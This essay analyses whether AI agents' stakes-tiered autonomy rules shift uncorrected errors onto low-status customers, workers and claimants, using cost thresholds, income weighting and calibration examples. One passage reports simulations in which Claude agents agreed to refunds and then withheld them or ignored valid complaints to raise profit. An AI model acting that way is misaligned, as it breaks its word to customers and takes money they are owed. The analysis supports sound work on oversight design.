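# Do stakes-tiered agent autonomy rules shift harm onto low-status people?

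## What is a stakes-tiered autonomy rule, and what would count as shifting harm?

A stakes-tiered autonomy rule lets an AI agent act alone on cases ranked as low-stakes and requires a person to decide the rest. Companies and public agencies use such rules because their staff cannot check everything an agent does, and because much of it seems too minor to check. Organisations usually rank stakes by the money involved, the seniority of the person affected or the importance to the organisation itself. A junior employee's expense claim, a small customer's complaint and a borderline benefit claim all rank low on those scales, so the agent's unchecked mistakes may fall mainly on people with little means of correcting them.

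An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal over several steps by choosing and carrying out actions. There is no settled definition, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), but agents usually plan, decide and act independently. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with access to tools such as a customer database or a payment system. An agent that misreads a refund policy can therefore withhold money a customer is owed, not just give a wrong answer.

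Software agents that follow fixed rules are much older than language-model agents, and most of the evidence on how automated decisions affected claimants, taxpayers and borrowers comes from these older systems. The guidance and product documentation on tiers covers language-model agents, and it rarely describes outcomes as well as settings.

### One refund request, three tiers

*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a page of design advice from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, tells builders to sort an agent's actions by impact and reversibility. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own ("autonomous"). For medium-risk actions, it goes ahead and an operator is told ("notify"). For high-risk or irreversible actions, it must wait for a person's explicit consent ("approve").

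Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a $40 lamp arrived broken (this example is not from AWS). The agent reads the message, finds the order, checks the complaint against the returns policy and decides to issue a refund. Before the payment goes through, software between the agent and the payment system looks up the tier for this kind of refund. In the autonomous tier, the payment goes through and no employee sees the case. In the notify tier, the payment also goes through, but the system tells an employee about it. In the approve tier, the payment waits while a reviewer reads a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and a history of the agent's steps. The system logs who decided, when and why. If no reviewer responds in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or falls back to what AWS calls a safe default.

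Only the approve tier involves escalation, which means the case goes from the agent to a person before the decision takes effect. A notification lets staff reverse a mistake afterwards, if somebody reads it. The unreviewed tier is the set of cases that the rule leaves wholly to the agent. If the rule sorts cases by a number, the threshold is the value above which a case goes to a person.

If the agent wrongly refuses a request, there may be no action to hold for approval. A refusal moves no money and may be only a polite message. Stripe, the payments company, explains in *Set up two-party approvals* that account holders can require a second person to approve refunds, either all of them or only those above a chosen amount. Refunds that AI agents attempt need approval by default, though the account holder can loosen or delete that rule. Stripe's list of triggers doesn't include refusing a refund.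 So even if a shop required approval for every refund above one dollar, its agent could refuse every request without an employee noticing.

Other designs send the whole case to a person instead of holding up the action. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, gives the example of a rule that hands a conversation to staff when the order total exceeds a set value. DBOS's developer documentation includes a sample refund agent that, for orders above a cost threshold, emails an administrator, who approves or rejects the request. These rules also catch wrongful refusals, since a person makes the decision.

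A third design restricts what the agent may do alone. Ramp, an expense-software company, lets its customers set the conditions under which its agent approves a claim by itself, according to *Use Policy Agent for approvals*. Exceptions go to people, who Ramp says need to look at only 10 to 15 percent of transactions. An agent that can only approve makes few adverse decisions (ones that refuse, remove or penalise) on its own, so employees have little to fear from the unreviewed tier. The harm a tiered rule can do therefore depends a good deal on whether the agent may refuse alone, which a dollar threshold does not specify.

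### What organisations count as stakes

Guidance from 2025 and 2026 emphasises reversibility most. IMDA lists four kinds of checkpoint that should require human approval: high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, atypical behaviour by the agent, and whatever limits the user sets. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends automated policy for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. Governments and developers now share the principle that people should decide at defined points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action, and that approval requirements should loosen as an agent proves reliable. The second part of this principle deserves some suspicion, because reliability is judged on an agent's overall record, which can be good even if the agent does badly with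 some small group.

IMDA reports on a deployed rule of this type at Dayos, a business-automation company. Before using an agent for its internal IT tickets, Dayos scored each type of ticket on the severity of a mistake, reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent closes 60 percent of tickets without an engineer, including password resets and access requests. It diagnoses another 30 percent, but an engineer must approve the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. A reviewer audits a cross-section of the automated tickets biweekly. The employee who filed the ticket can also contest the proposed fix, an option many affected people don't have.

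Sensitivity mostly refers to data and systems. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), written by six national cyber-security agencies from five countries, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions".

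Money plays a small part in the guidance. IMDA mentions a payment above a predefined amount as one example of a critical step. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) predicts that banks will use both the amount and the level of risk to decide whether an agent acts autonomously, is supervised after the fact or needs human validation, and that they will prohibit some acts altogether. It leaves the choice of thresholds to future work. The sample policy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a value threshold only to updates of records. Every order, payment and deletion goes to a person whatever its value, because it is irreversible, so somebody would review even the $40 refund.

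By contrast, the product companies Stripe, Intercom and DBOS all offer or demonstrate a monetary cut-off, and a developer's forum post, *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, starts from one. This is probably because every order record already contains an amount, whereas someone has to judge whether an action is reversible. None of these sources gives a figure that a named company applies to its customers.

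IMDA and AWS do not list rank or account value among their triggers, but some vendors' help pages do. Another of Intercom's example rules hands over the conversation when a field called "VIP_customer" is true, and Avochato's *AI Agent Escalation* suggests tagging "known VIP accounts" so that they always reach a person. Fin's *Drawing the AI-to-human line, and deciding who's accountable for it* names both vulnerable customers and premium accounts as groups that may need more personal service, so the same mechanism can serve either group. Requests from high-ranking people do not always go to a human. Ramp's example of automatic approval is a vice-president's seat upgrade that is within policy and under the threshold, and the vice-president presumably welcomes the automatic approval.

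All of this evidence is weak. The help pages show that a company can route by status with a few clicks, but not how many companies do so or what happens to everyone else. First-hand accounts of rank-based rules in use are scarce.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver level describes the arrangement behind a stakes-tiered rule. The agent plans and acts by itself and turns to the user only when it meets something it cannot resolve, needs a password, or wants to take a consequential action. They consider this level ideal for work with many lower-stakes decisions because, they argue, mistakes there carry no significant risk. They leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. In a case below the threshold,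 the approver effectively has no role, and the agent operates much as it would at the observer level, where people can read the logs and pull an emergency switch.

### The deployer's loss and the affected person's harm

"No significant risk" doesn't specify who bears the risk. The deployer is the company or agency that runs the agent and sets the rule, and the affected person is the worker, customer, claimant or borrower the agent makes a decision about. When a decision is wrong, the deployer's loss is the damage to the deployer, and the affected person's harm is the damage to that person, whether in money, time, health or standing.

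An agent's error can benefit the deployer and harm the customer. If a shop's agent wrongly refuses a $40 refund, the shop keeps the $40 and risks some goodwill, while the customer loses $40 and may also pay a late fee on an electricity bill the money would have covered. If the agent wrongly pays the refund, only the shop loses. A deployer that counts only its own losses will send a case to a human reviewer when the loss the reviewer would prevent exceeds the cost of the review, without considering the customer's lost $40 or late fee.

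Controls in real deployments often guard against the deployer's losses. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company that also appears in IMDA's framework, runs its payroll through an agent. Each month, the human-resources director caps the total bank transfer at base salary plus a margin, and hardware blocks anything above the cap. The cap stops the agent from overpaying but not from underpaying an employee, though another check might catch that mistake.

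The same tilt appears in some of the advice. The six cyber agencies want human approval "where the cost of error is high", Cybersecurity Dive reports, and their examples are system resets, network egress (data leaving the network) and the deletion of critical records. Those examples suit a document about cyber security, but they are a poor guide to which benefit claims a human should review.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score an agent on twelve dimensions. On one, a decision confined to a single task scores low and an enterprise-wide decision scores high. On another, effects on a single user score low and enterprise-wide or public-facing effects score high. An internal agent that rejects employees' leave requests one at a time would score low on both. Credit and underwriting decisions appear only on a supplementary checklist, which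 affects the recommended controls but not the risk tier. A high score on any dimension puts the agent in the top tier, though, so a public-facing benefits agent would be in that tier anyway.

Some guidance does consider the people a decision affects. IMDA counts final decisions in healthcare and law as high-stakes, and warns that a wrong medical appointment may affect a patient's health. It also describes X0PA, a recruitment-software company, which keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection because the consequences for candidates are serious. Data-protection law likewise takes into account how significantly a decision affects the individual.

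Reversibility could also protect affected people, if organisations measured it from those people's side. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, the manual for an industrial agent platform, defines an action as reversible when you can undo its effect without a second operation and without lasting consequence. An email to a customer fails that test, so HiveMQ would put it under the strictest level of oversight, and a notice refusing a refund would need a person's approval. A shop that asks only whether it could pay the refund later would conclude that the notice doesn't need approval.

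The same difficulty arises when no reviewer replies. By default, HiveMQ proceeds after five minutes as if the action had been approved, although its manual recommends rejection for high-impact actions. IMDA advises denying the action, and Stripe lets an approval request expire after 14 days. Denial is sensible when the pending action is deleting a database, but when it is a refund, denial protects the shop and leaves the customer without the money.

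Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request to the agent. When an agent screens claims or assigns shifts, the user is the agency or the manager. The claimant and the shift worker hold none of the five user roles, so requiring the user's approval does not give them a say.

### Low-status people, and what "shift" means

Low-status people are those with little rank, money or bargaining power relative to the deployer. The same person's status can therefore vary. A ward manager may have high status with the hospital that employs her and low status with the agency that assesses her disability claim. A tiered rule sorts cases by their stakes, not people by their status, so a rich customer's $40 complaint may go unreviewed while a poor household's large claim is reviewed. The rule burdens low-status people only if a disproportionate share of the unreviewed cases are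 theirs, which is a factual question whose answer varies by deployment.

Whether the rule *shifts* harm depends on the baseline, the arrangement it is compared with. There are three to distinguish: a person reviews every case, nobody reviews any case, or people do the same amount of review as under the tiered rule but spread it evenly over all cases. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, 900 small and 100 large, and gets 5 percent of each kind wrong, always to the affected person's disadvantage. Reviewers correct 60 percent of the errors in the cases they see, which is their catch rate. The tiered rule sends them the 100 large cases. With these invented numbers, the expected uncorrected errors are as follows.

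| Arrangement | Small cases (900) | Large cases (100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered rule | 45 | 2 | 47 |
| Every case reviewed | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No case reviewed | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Same review, spread evenly | 42.3 | 4.7 | 47 |

Compared with human review of every case, the tiered rule adds 27 errors, all in small cases. Compared with no review, it makes nobody worse off, because small cases fare just as badly either way and three errors in large cases are corrected. One might still object that the protection went to those who needed it least, but that objection concerns unequal benefit rather than a shift in harm. Compared with evenly spread review, the tiered rule literally shifts harm, because the total stays at 47 errors while 2.7 of them move from large cases to small ones.

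More generally, let *e* be the agent's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *r* the share of all cases that people review. Under the tiered rule, a small case ends in an uncorrected error with probability *e*. That probability would be *e*(1 − *c*) if people reviewed every case, and *e*(1 − *cr*) if they spread the same amount of review evenly. The tiered rule therefore adds a risk of *ec* to a small case in the first comparison and *ecr* in the second, or 3 percentage points and 0.3 points in the example. It's a little surprising that the literal shift, *ecr*, grows with the share of cases people review. If they handled 40 percent of cases, as at Dayos, the 0.3 would become 1.2.

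The right baseline depends on what the deployer would otherwise have done. Full review is the natural comparison for an agency whose caseworkers used to read each file, and no review for a firm that would have let the agent run unsupervised. Comparing with evenly spread review best isolates the effect of the ranking, because the amount of human work stays the same and only who receives it changes. A critic who cites the 27 extra errors is partly criticising the decision to employ fewer reviewers, which may be a good criticism but is separate from the effect of tiers.

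The calculation also overstates the benefit of universal review because it assumes that reviewers catch 60 percent of errors whether they see 100 cases or 1,000. HiveMQ warns that a constant stream of requests reduces the attention each one receives, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises deployers to cap each reviewer's load. If the catch rate fell to 10 percent under the larger load, reviewing everything would leave 40.5 errors in the small cases and 4.5 in the large ones. Compared with the tiered rule, small cases would gain very little and large cases would do worse.

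These figures count errors but don't measure how much each one hurts. Moving 2.7 errors from large cases to small ones reduces total harm if mistakes in large cases are worse for the people who suffer them. But a wrongly refused $4,000 refund may be an accounting nuisance to a corporate client, while a wrongly refused $40 refund may leave a household short of money for the week. In that case, ranking cases by money directs review to the error that hurts less.

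## How does a threshold based on money decide whose errors go unchecked?

A deployer that ranks cases by money is usually making a reasonable calculation about its own costs. Every human review costs something, and it pays off only when the agent has made a mistake and the reviewer catches it. From here on, let *p* be the probability that the agent's decision is wrong, *r* the catch rate, *L* the deployer's loss from a wrong decision and *c* the cost of one review. (The letters *r* and *c* meant something else in the previous section's formula.) A review corrects a mistake with probability *pr*, so on average it saves the deployer *prL*. The deployer gains by reviewing a case when

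*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

If the agent's error rate and the reviewers' catch rate are the same for every case, only *L* varies, and the rule becomes a threshold where reviewers check only the cases with *L* above *c*/(*pr*). With an error rate of 5 percent, a catch rate of 80 percent and a cost of $8 per review, the threshold is $200.

Several technical papers derive versions of this rule. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a junior agent that can pass its task to a more reliable senior. At the last step, the junior should hand over if its estimated chance of being right is below *q* − γ/*L*, where *q* is the senior's reliability, γ is the cost of the handover and *L* is the loss from a mistake. This means the gain in reliability times the loss must exceed the cost of the handover. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler condition for language-model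 agents, which should escalate when the probability of error exceeds the cost of human labour divided by the cost of a mistake. This is the same inequality with *r* set to 1, because the paper treats the human's own preference as the right answer. It assigns both costs to the person who delegates the task. One of its test tasks is loan approval, and the calculation does not include the loss to an applicant whom the agent wrongly turns down.

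Banks applied the idea to fraud long before language-model agents. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) uses statistical classifiers to estimate the probability that a transfer is fraudulent. The bank should step in when that probability exceeds the fixed cost of investigating divided by the amount of the transfer. In the paper's example, a €1,000 transfer has a 10 percent chance of being fraudulent. Letting it through costs €100 on average and investigating costs €10, so the bank treats it as fraud even though it is probably legitimate. By the same formula, a €60 transfer would need a fraud probability above 16.7 percent before the bank stepped in.

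Agent designers often reduce the rule to a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent escalate when its confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds an "autonomous spending limit". A developer who sets such a limit in effect solves the inequality once, for an assumed *p* and *r*, and applies the answer to everyone.

### Ten thousand disputes

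Suppose an online marketplace has 10,000 disputes to settle, 9,000 for $60 each and 1,000 for $2,000 each. Its agent gets 5 percent wrong, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors in the decisions they check. Assume for now that a wrong decision costs the customer the disputed sum and costs the marketplace the same amount in lost business. A review is worth $2.40 to the marketplace on a small dispute (0.05 × 0.8 × $60) and $80 on a large one. Each review costs $8, so the marketplace reviews only the large disputes. The table compares this rule with the three baselines, again with invented numbers.

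| Arrangement | Uncorrected errors, small disputes | Uncorrected errors, large disputes | Customers' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered rule (1,000 reviews) | 450 | 10 | $47,000 |
| No review | 450 | 50 | $127,000 |
| Full review (10,000 reviews) | 90 | 10 | $25,400 |
| 1,000 reviews spread at random | 414 | 46 | $116,840 |

As before, the tiered rule shifts nothing compared with no review. It only spares 40 customers with large disputes an error.

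Compared with full review, 360 more customers get a wrong decision, all in small disputes, and together they lose $21,600. The marketplace saves $72,000 in reviewing costs. One could call this a shift of costs from the marketplace to its customers, although the marketplace saves much more than the customers lose.

The threshold again shifts harm between customers only in comparison with random review, moving 36 of the 460 errors from large disputes to small ones. The risk of an uncorrected error rises from 4.6 percent to 5 percent for someone with a small dispute and falls from 4.6 percent to 1 percent for someone with a large one. Customers together lose $69,840 less, because 36 errors of $60 replace 36 errors of $2,000. Anyone who objects to this trade has to argue that dollars are the wrong measure of what people lose.

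### Weighting the loss by income

Welfare economists make a standard version of that argument. An extra dollar matters less to people the more they already have, so the same hardship corresponds to fewer dollars when it happens to a poor person. Conventional benefit–cost analysis adds up dollars regardless of who gains or loses them. *Benefit–cost analysis and distributional weights* describes a long scholarly tradition of correcting for this by multiplying each person's gains and losses by a "distributional weight" that falls as income rises.

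The simplest weights come from logarithmic utility, the assumption that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to income, so a person with a tenth of the income gets ten times the weight. Suppose the customers with $60 disputes earn a tenth of what the customers with $2,000 disputes earn. If the marketplace replaces its own loss *L* with the affected person's harm, weighted for income, the $60 counts as $600. Reviewing a small dispute is then worth $24, more than the $8 it costs, so the marketplace would now review it.

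Reviewing a large dispute is still worth $80, so if the marketplace can do only 1,000 reviews, the large disputes get all of them. With logarithmic utility, then, weighting is a reason to hire more reviewers rather than move existing ones to smaller disputes.

Other weights would change even that. The usual formula for a weight is (reference income ÷ person's income) raised to a power ε, which measures how quickly the value of a dollar falls as income rises. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* assumes ε = 1 (logarithmic utility) when it compares present with future consumption, though it also cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. The *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, uses 1.3 for weights between income groups. *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (Acland, 2025) uses 1.6, the midpoint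 of a range of 1.2 to 2.0 from a recent meta-analysis. At that value, a dollar counts about 2.5 times as much for a US household on $40,000 as for one at the median, and about half as much for a household on $138,000.

| ε | Source | Weight at a tenth of the income | Value of reviewing a $60 dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | HM Treasury, discounting | 10 | $24 |
| 1.3 | UK government, welfare weights | 20 | $48 |
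| 1.6 | Acland, midpoint | 40 | $96 |
| 2.0 | Acland, upper end | 100 | $240 |

When ε is 1.6 or higher, reviewing a small dispute is worth more than the $80 gained from reviewing a large one, so the small disputes should go to reviewers first. The order of the queue therefore depends on a parameter whose value economists have not settled, and on how they treat extreme weights. Acland recommends keeping every weight between 0.2 and 5 to avoid a "tyranny of the poor", in which effects on the poorest swamp everything else, but admits that these limits are arbitrary. Under them, one person's dollar counts for at most 25 times another's and reviewing a $60 dispute is worth at most $60, so the large disputes go first whatever ε is.

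Acland and Greenberg's *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs* separates "utility weights", which correct only for the fact that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person, from weights that express a concern for equity itself. A deployer could accept utility weights without holding any view about inequality. Someone who thinks harm to badly-off people matters more, even when the harm is no greater, would want steeper weights.

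The practical objection is that a shop doesn't know its customers' incomes. It would have to ask, or guess from postcodes and purchases, and customers might reasonably resent either. Even good income data can mislead. Acland points out that weights based on income before tax and benefits are too high for poor households and too low for rich ones, and household size matters too. *The use of distributional weights in benefit-cost analysis* argues that fair weights are easier to design than many economists believe, but that the information they require may be a reason to settle for simpler ones. A benefits agency is much better placed than a shop because it usually has the claimant's income on file.

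A deeper objection is that the weighting ignores who pays for the review. Hemel, a law professor at New York University, criticises standards that count either the benefits of redistribution or its costs but not both (2025). The marketplace example so far weights the customer's $60 but leaves the $8 cost of review unweighted. If the marketplace recovers that cost through a fee on small disputes, the same low-income customers pay it, so the $8 must also be multiplied by ten. The review then has a weighted benefit of $24 and a weighted cost of $80, and is no longer worth doing. In unweighted terms, those customers would be paying $8 for an expected benefit of $2.40. Weighting therefore justifies the review only if somebody richer bears the cost, such as shareholders or the customers with large disputes.

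Correcting a wrong refusal doesn't seem to be redistribution, since the customer was owed the money. That is a reason to correct known errors whatever the customer's income. But it doesn't tell a deployer how much to spend looking for unknown errors. To decide that, the deployer needs some way to compare harms.

Governments that use weights do so cautiously. British officials who apply them must also show the unweighted figures. In the United States, the Biden administration's guidance for regulators gave weights an important role, but the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025. The British and American guidance was written for public spending and regulation, so applying weights to an agent's review threshold is an extrapolation.

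### When the error saves the deployer money

The example so far assumed that the marketplace loses whatever its customers lose. That is generous to deployers, since a wrongful refusal can leave them better off. Suppose the marketplace's agent wrongly refuses $60 refunds, one in ten of the wronged customers leaves, and each customer who leaves would have brought in $200 of future profit. Each refusal then costs the marketplace an expected $20 but saves it $60, so *L* is minus $40 and no review can pay for itself, however cheap it is. A marketplace that sets its threshold by its own gains and losses will leave these errors unchecked, even if it doesn't intend to.

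Designers of fraud systems count some of the customer's trouble, but as a cost to the company. *FraudFox* (2026) adds a "friction" term for honest customers whose orders the system flags, and measures it as the cost of a coupon or as a reduction in the customer's lifetime value. Under this measure, a customer who is upset but keeps buying costs the company nothing beyond the coupon.

Who complains also affects how often a wrong refusal costs the deployer money. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) analyses call centres where the first person a customer reaches has limited authority to pay out. To get more, the customer has to go to a manager and put up with further hassle, and the company saves money whenever someone gives up. A University of Minnesota summary adds that this design makes people less likely to pursue minor claims. It also deters illegitimate claims,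 which is a legitimate reason to use it. *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019) cites survey evidence that women, African Americans and Latinos may face a greater burden from this hassle. This research concerns human staff, but the same model would fit an agent that can refuse claims but cannot pay them.

Language-model agents have behaved this way in simulation. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models run a virtual vending-machine business for a year. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar, then withheld the money because "every dollar matters". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5, set a record average balance of $11,182 while ignoring complaints that should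 have led to refunds. The customers were simulated, and the operators told the agents to make money. A real shop would normally also give its agent a returns policy. The tests still show that an agent can refuse refunds for profit without being told to, and a money threshold lets it decide small refunds without human review.

People who are easy to replace fare worse under the same arithmetic. Suppose two customers have identical $60 complaints, but one will bring the marketplace $60 in future profit and the other $5,000. If each has a 20 percent chance of leaving when the agent gets the complaint wrong, the expected losses, ignoring the refund itself, are $12 and $1,000. A review is then worth 48 cents to the marketplace for the first customer and $40 for the second, although the error would harm both equally. For a worker, the corresponding loss is what the employer would spend on finding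 and training a replacement. That may be very little for a warehouse temp and a great deal for a senior engineer, even if the disputed overtime payment is the same.

### Error rates in the unreviewed tier

The example also used the same error rate for both tiers, but the agent's actual rates could differ. At $60 a case, the marketplace would start reviewing small disputes only if the agent got more than 16.7 percent of them wrong. If it got 16 percent wrong, the rule would still leave small disputes unreviewed, as designed, and there would be 1,440 uncorrected errors in the small tier and 10 in the large one.

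The marketplace might not notice, either, because reviewers see only large disputes, and an estimate of *p* based on their corrections describes only that tier. Checking a random sample of small cases would fix this, provided the deployer breaks the results down far enough. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million job applications that the assessment company pymetrics had scored with machine-learning models, not language-model agents. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 below which US guidelines suggest a closer look. But when each position was considered separately, 10.6 percent of positions fell short of the standard for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from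 Black applicants. These are selection rates, not error rates, but an average error rate can also hide high error rates in some groups of cases.

### Small errors that repeat or coincide

A threshold on single transactions treats each one as the whole story. Suppose an agent decides every month whether each of 9,000 people gets a $60 travel allowance, and wrongly refuses 5 percent of the time. Over a year that makes 5,400 errors worth $324,000. If the errors strike at random, about half the people never suffer one and only about 20 people lose four or more payments. But if the agent misreads the same 450 records every month, those 450 people lose $720 each and everyone else loses nothing. The total is identical, and no single decision comes near a $200 threshold. (Australia's errors in apportioning benefit claimants' income, which a later section covers, also came from one faulty method applied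 many times.)

Repeated errors should change the deployer's own calculation. If reviewing one case fixes the record for the rest of the year, the review is worth twelve times $2.40, or $28.80, which exceeds its $8 cost. This holds even if the deployer counts only its own losses, as long as the refusals cost it something. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) warns of a related problem, in which a system that weighs mistakes only by transaction value may miss the early frauds on a stolen card. A threshold on each person's running total would catch some of these cases, but it would still miss people who suffer one small error from each of many deployers.

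Researchers study that last possibility as algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), argued that monoculture carries risks even when conditions are stable, and noted the common worry that an applicant whom the shared algorithm rates badly could be locked out of a whole market. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 5 percent of good applicants, all three refuse one good applicant in 8,000 when their errors are independent, but one in 20 when they use the same model.

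Real systems fall between these extremes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike across decision-makers, while results for sharing a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt) were mixed. In the pymetrics data, 4 percent of people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them, more than chance would predict. Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an experiment that had sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies, where rejections looked independent across employers. They also ran a sample of pymetrics applicants through 495 models, and no applicant was rejected by all of them. Applicants would need about 25 applications to be almost sure of one recommendation, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent. These results don't show that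 the rejections were mistaken, since some people may have been poor candidates for the jobs they chose.

Language models make many of the same mistakes even when different companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the rankings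 were independent.

Correlation also weakens the obvious remedy of having a second agent check the small cases for a few cents each. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model carried about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. Using a copy of the agent as the checker would reduce *c* to almost nothing, but it would also reduce *r*.

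Sceptics have two good replies. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that "too much" agreement depends on how much one expected. Models may fail together because some questions are hard, and a baseline that ignores difficulty will then exaggerate their dependence. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up unemployed whether or not firms share an algorithm, because a firm that loses its favourite candidate hires the next one. More people miss out under monoculture only if each firm hires everyone above a set score, which they consider unrealistic for jobs. A market simulation by Kim and colleagues fits their view. When places were limited, the applicants who found jobs got ones they preferred more if all firms used the same model.

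This reply is convincing for hiring but much less so for the cases that stakes-tiered rules usually cover. Refunds, expense claims and benefit entitlements don't come in fixed numbers. Each claim is judged against a standard, and no other shop will pay a refund that the first one wrongly refused. In these decisions, correlated errors concentrate mistakes on the same people without raising the expected number of mistakes. A person whose documents confuse a shop's agent may also confuse the agents at the bank and the benefits office, and each will record only a minor error.

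### What the threshold buys

Full review would cost people with small disputes money and make them wait longer. If a review takes 15 minutes, the marketplace's 9,000 small disputes need 2,250 hours of work, more than a full-time employee does in a year. Reviewers would correct 360 of the agent's errors, but customers would also have to wait for them to review 8,550 decisions that the agent had got right. For somebody short of cash, an immediate $60 refund may well be worth a slightly higher risk of error.

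The best evidence on such gains comes from the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised experiment from August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. Half the workers or slightly fewer got a language-model agent that handled standardised requests, less than 10 percent of all chats, while they supervised it and dealt with everything else. Chats became shorter, and customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem. The workers also interrupted their other chats less often and gave them more attention, as defenders of tiers say should happen when an agent takes the routine work.

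Ratings for the chats that the agent could handle fell substantially, though, even as service across all chats got faster and its quality hardly changed. Customers with routine requests therefore had a worse experience, while customers with unusual ones gained some of the workers' attention. This is a modest, measured example of the shift at issue, but Alibaba sorted chats by how standardised they were, not by money, and a worker was responsible for every chat the agent handled. Only 17 percent of chats received a rating, and the experiment doesn't show whether customers with routine requests were poorer than the rest.

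A money threshold also makes good use of scarce reviewers. In the marketplace example, 1,000 reviews prevent $80,000 of customers' losses if they go to large disputes and $10,160 if they are assigned at random. Some of that protection goes to people who aren't rich. Among people with similar incomes, the larger loss is nearly always the worse one, so a tenant fighting for a $2,000 deposit needs a human reviewer more than a neighbour contesting a $60 cleaning charge.

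## What happens when the agent itself judges which cases matter?

In many agents, the model decides case by case whether to call in a person, rather than following a fixed dollar threshold. It may do so because it is unsure of its answer or because the case looks important. Cases it considers routine go unreviewed. If the model misunderstands a case, it may decide it wrongly and also fail to send it to anyone who would notice the mistake.

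### Escalation by uncertainty

In the simplest version, selective classification, the model makes a prediction and attaches a confidence to it, usually the probability it gives its own answer. Software puts the prediction into effect if the confidence is at or above a cut-off. Otherwise, the model abstains and a person decides. Raising the cut-off sends more cases to people and normally makes the remaining automated decisions more accurate.

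The outcome depends on how well the agent is calibrated. If it is well calibrated, about 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right. But a model can be calibrated on average and still be badly miscalibrated for one group.

Suppose an agent decides 1,000 claims for a benefits office, 900 from people with ordinary payslips and 100 from people with irregular earnings. The office sends a claim to reviewers when the agent's confidence is below 80 percent, and the reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors in the claims they see. The agent is 98 percent confident in 700 of the ordinary claims and gets 14 wrong. It is 70 percent confident in the other 200 and gets 60 wrong, so its confidence in ordinary claims is accurate. It is 95 percent confident in every irregular claim because it reads them as if they were ordinary, but it gets 30 of them wrong. With these invented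 numbers, the uncorrected errors are as follows.

| Arrangement | Ordinary claims (900) | Irregular claims (100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 74 | 30 | 104 |
| 200 reviews at random | 62.2 | 25.2 | 87.4 |
| 200 reviews by confidence, agent overconfident about irregular claims | 26 | 30 | 56 |
| 200 reviews by confidence, agent calibrated for both groups | 42 | 14 | 56 |

In the last row, the agent is 70 percent confident in the irregular claims, so 300 claims fall below the cut-off and reviewers take 200 of them at random. The total is the same as in the row above because reviewers see 200 claims with a 30 percent error rate either way. Overconfidence moves 16 errors onto people with irregular earnings, and an agency that tracks only its overall error rate would miss this shift.

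DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove a general result that explains this. If a model overstates its chance of being right by a constant amount, its effective cut-off for escalating falls by the same amount. The agent in the example overstates its accuracy on irregular claims by 25 percentage points, so it escalates one only if its real chance of being right is below 55 percent.

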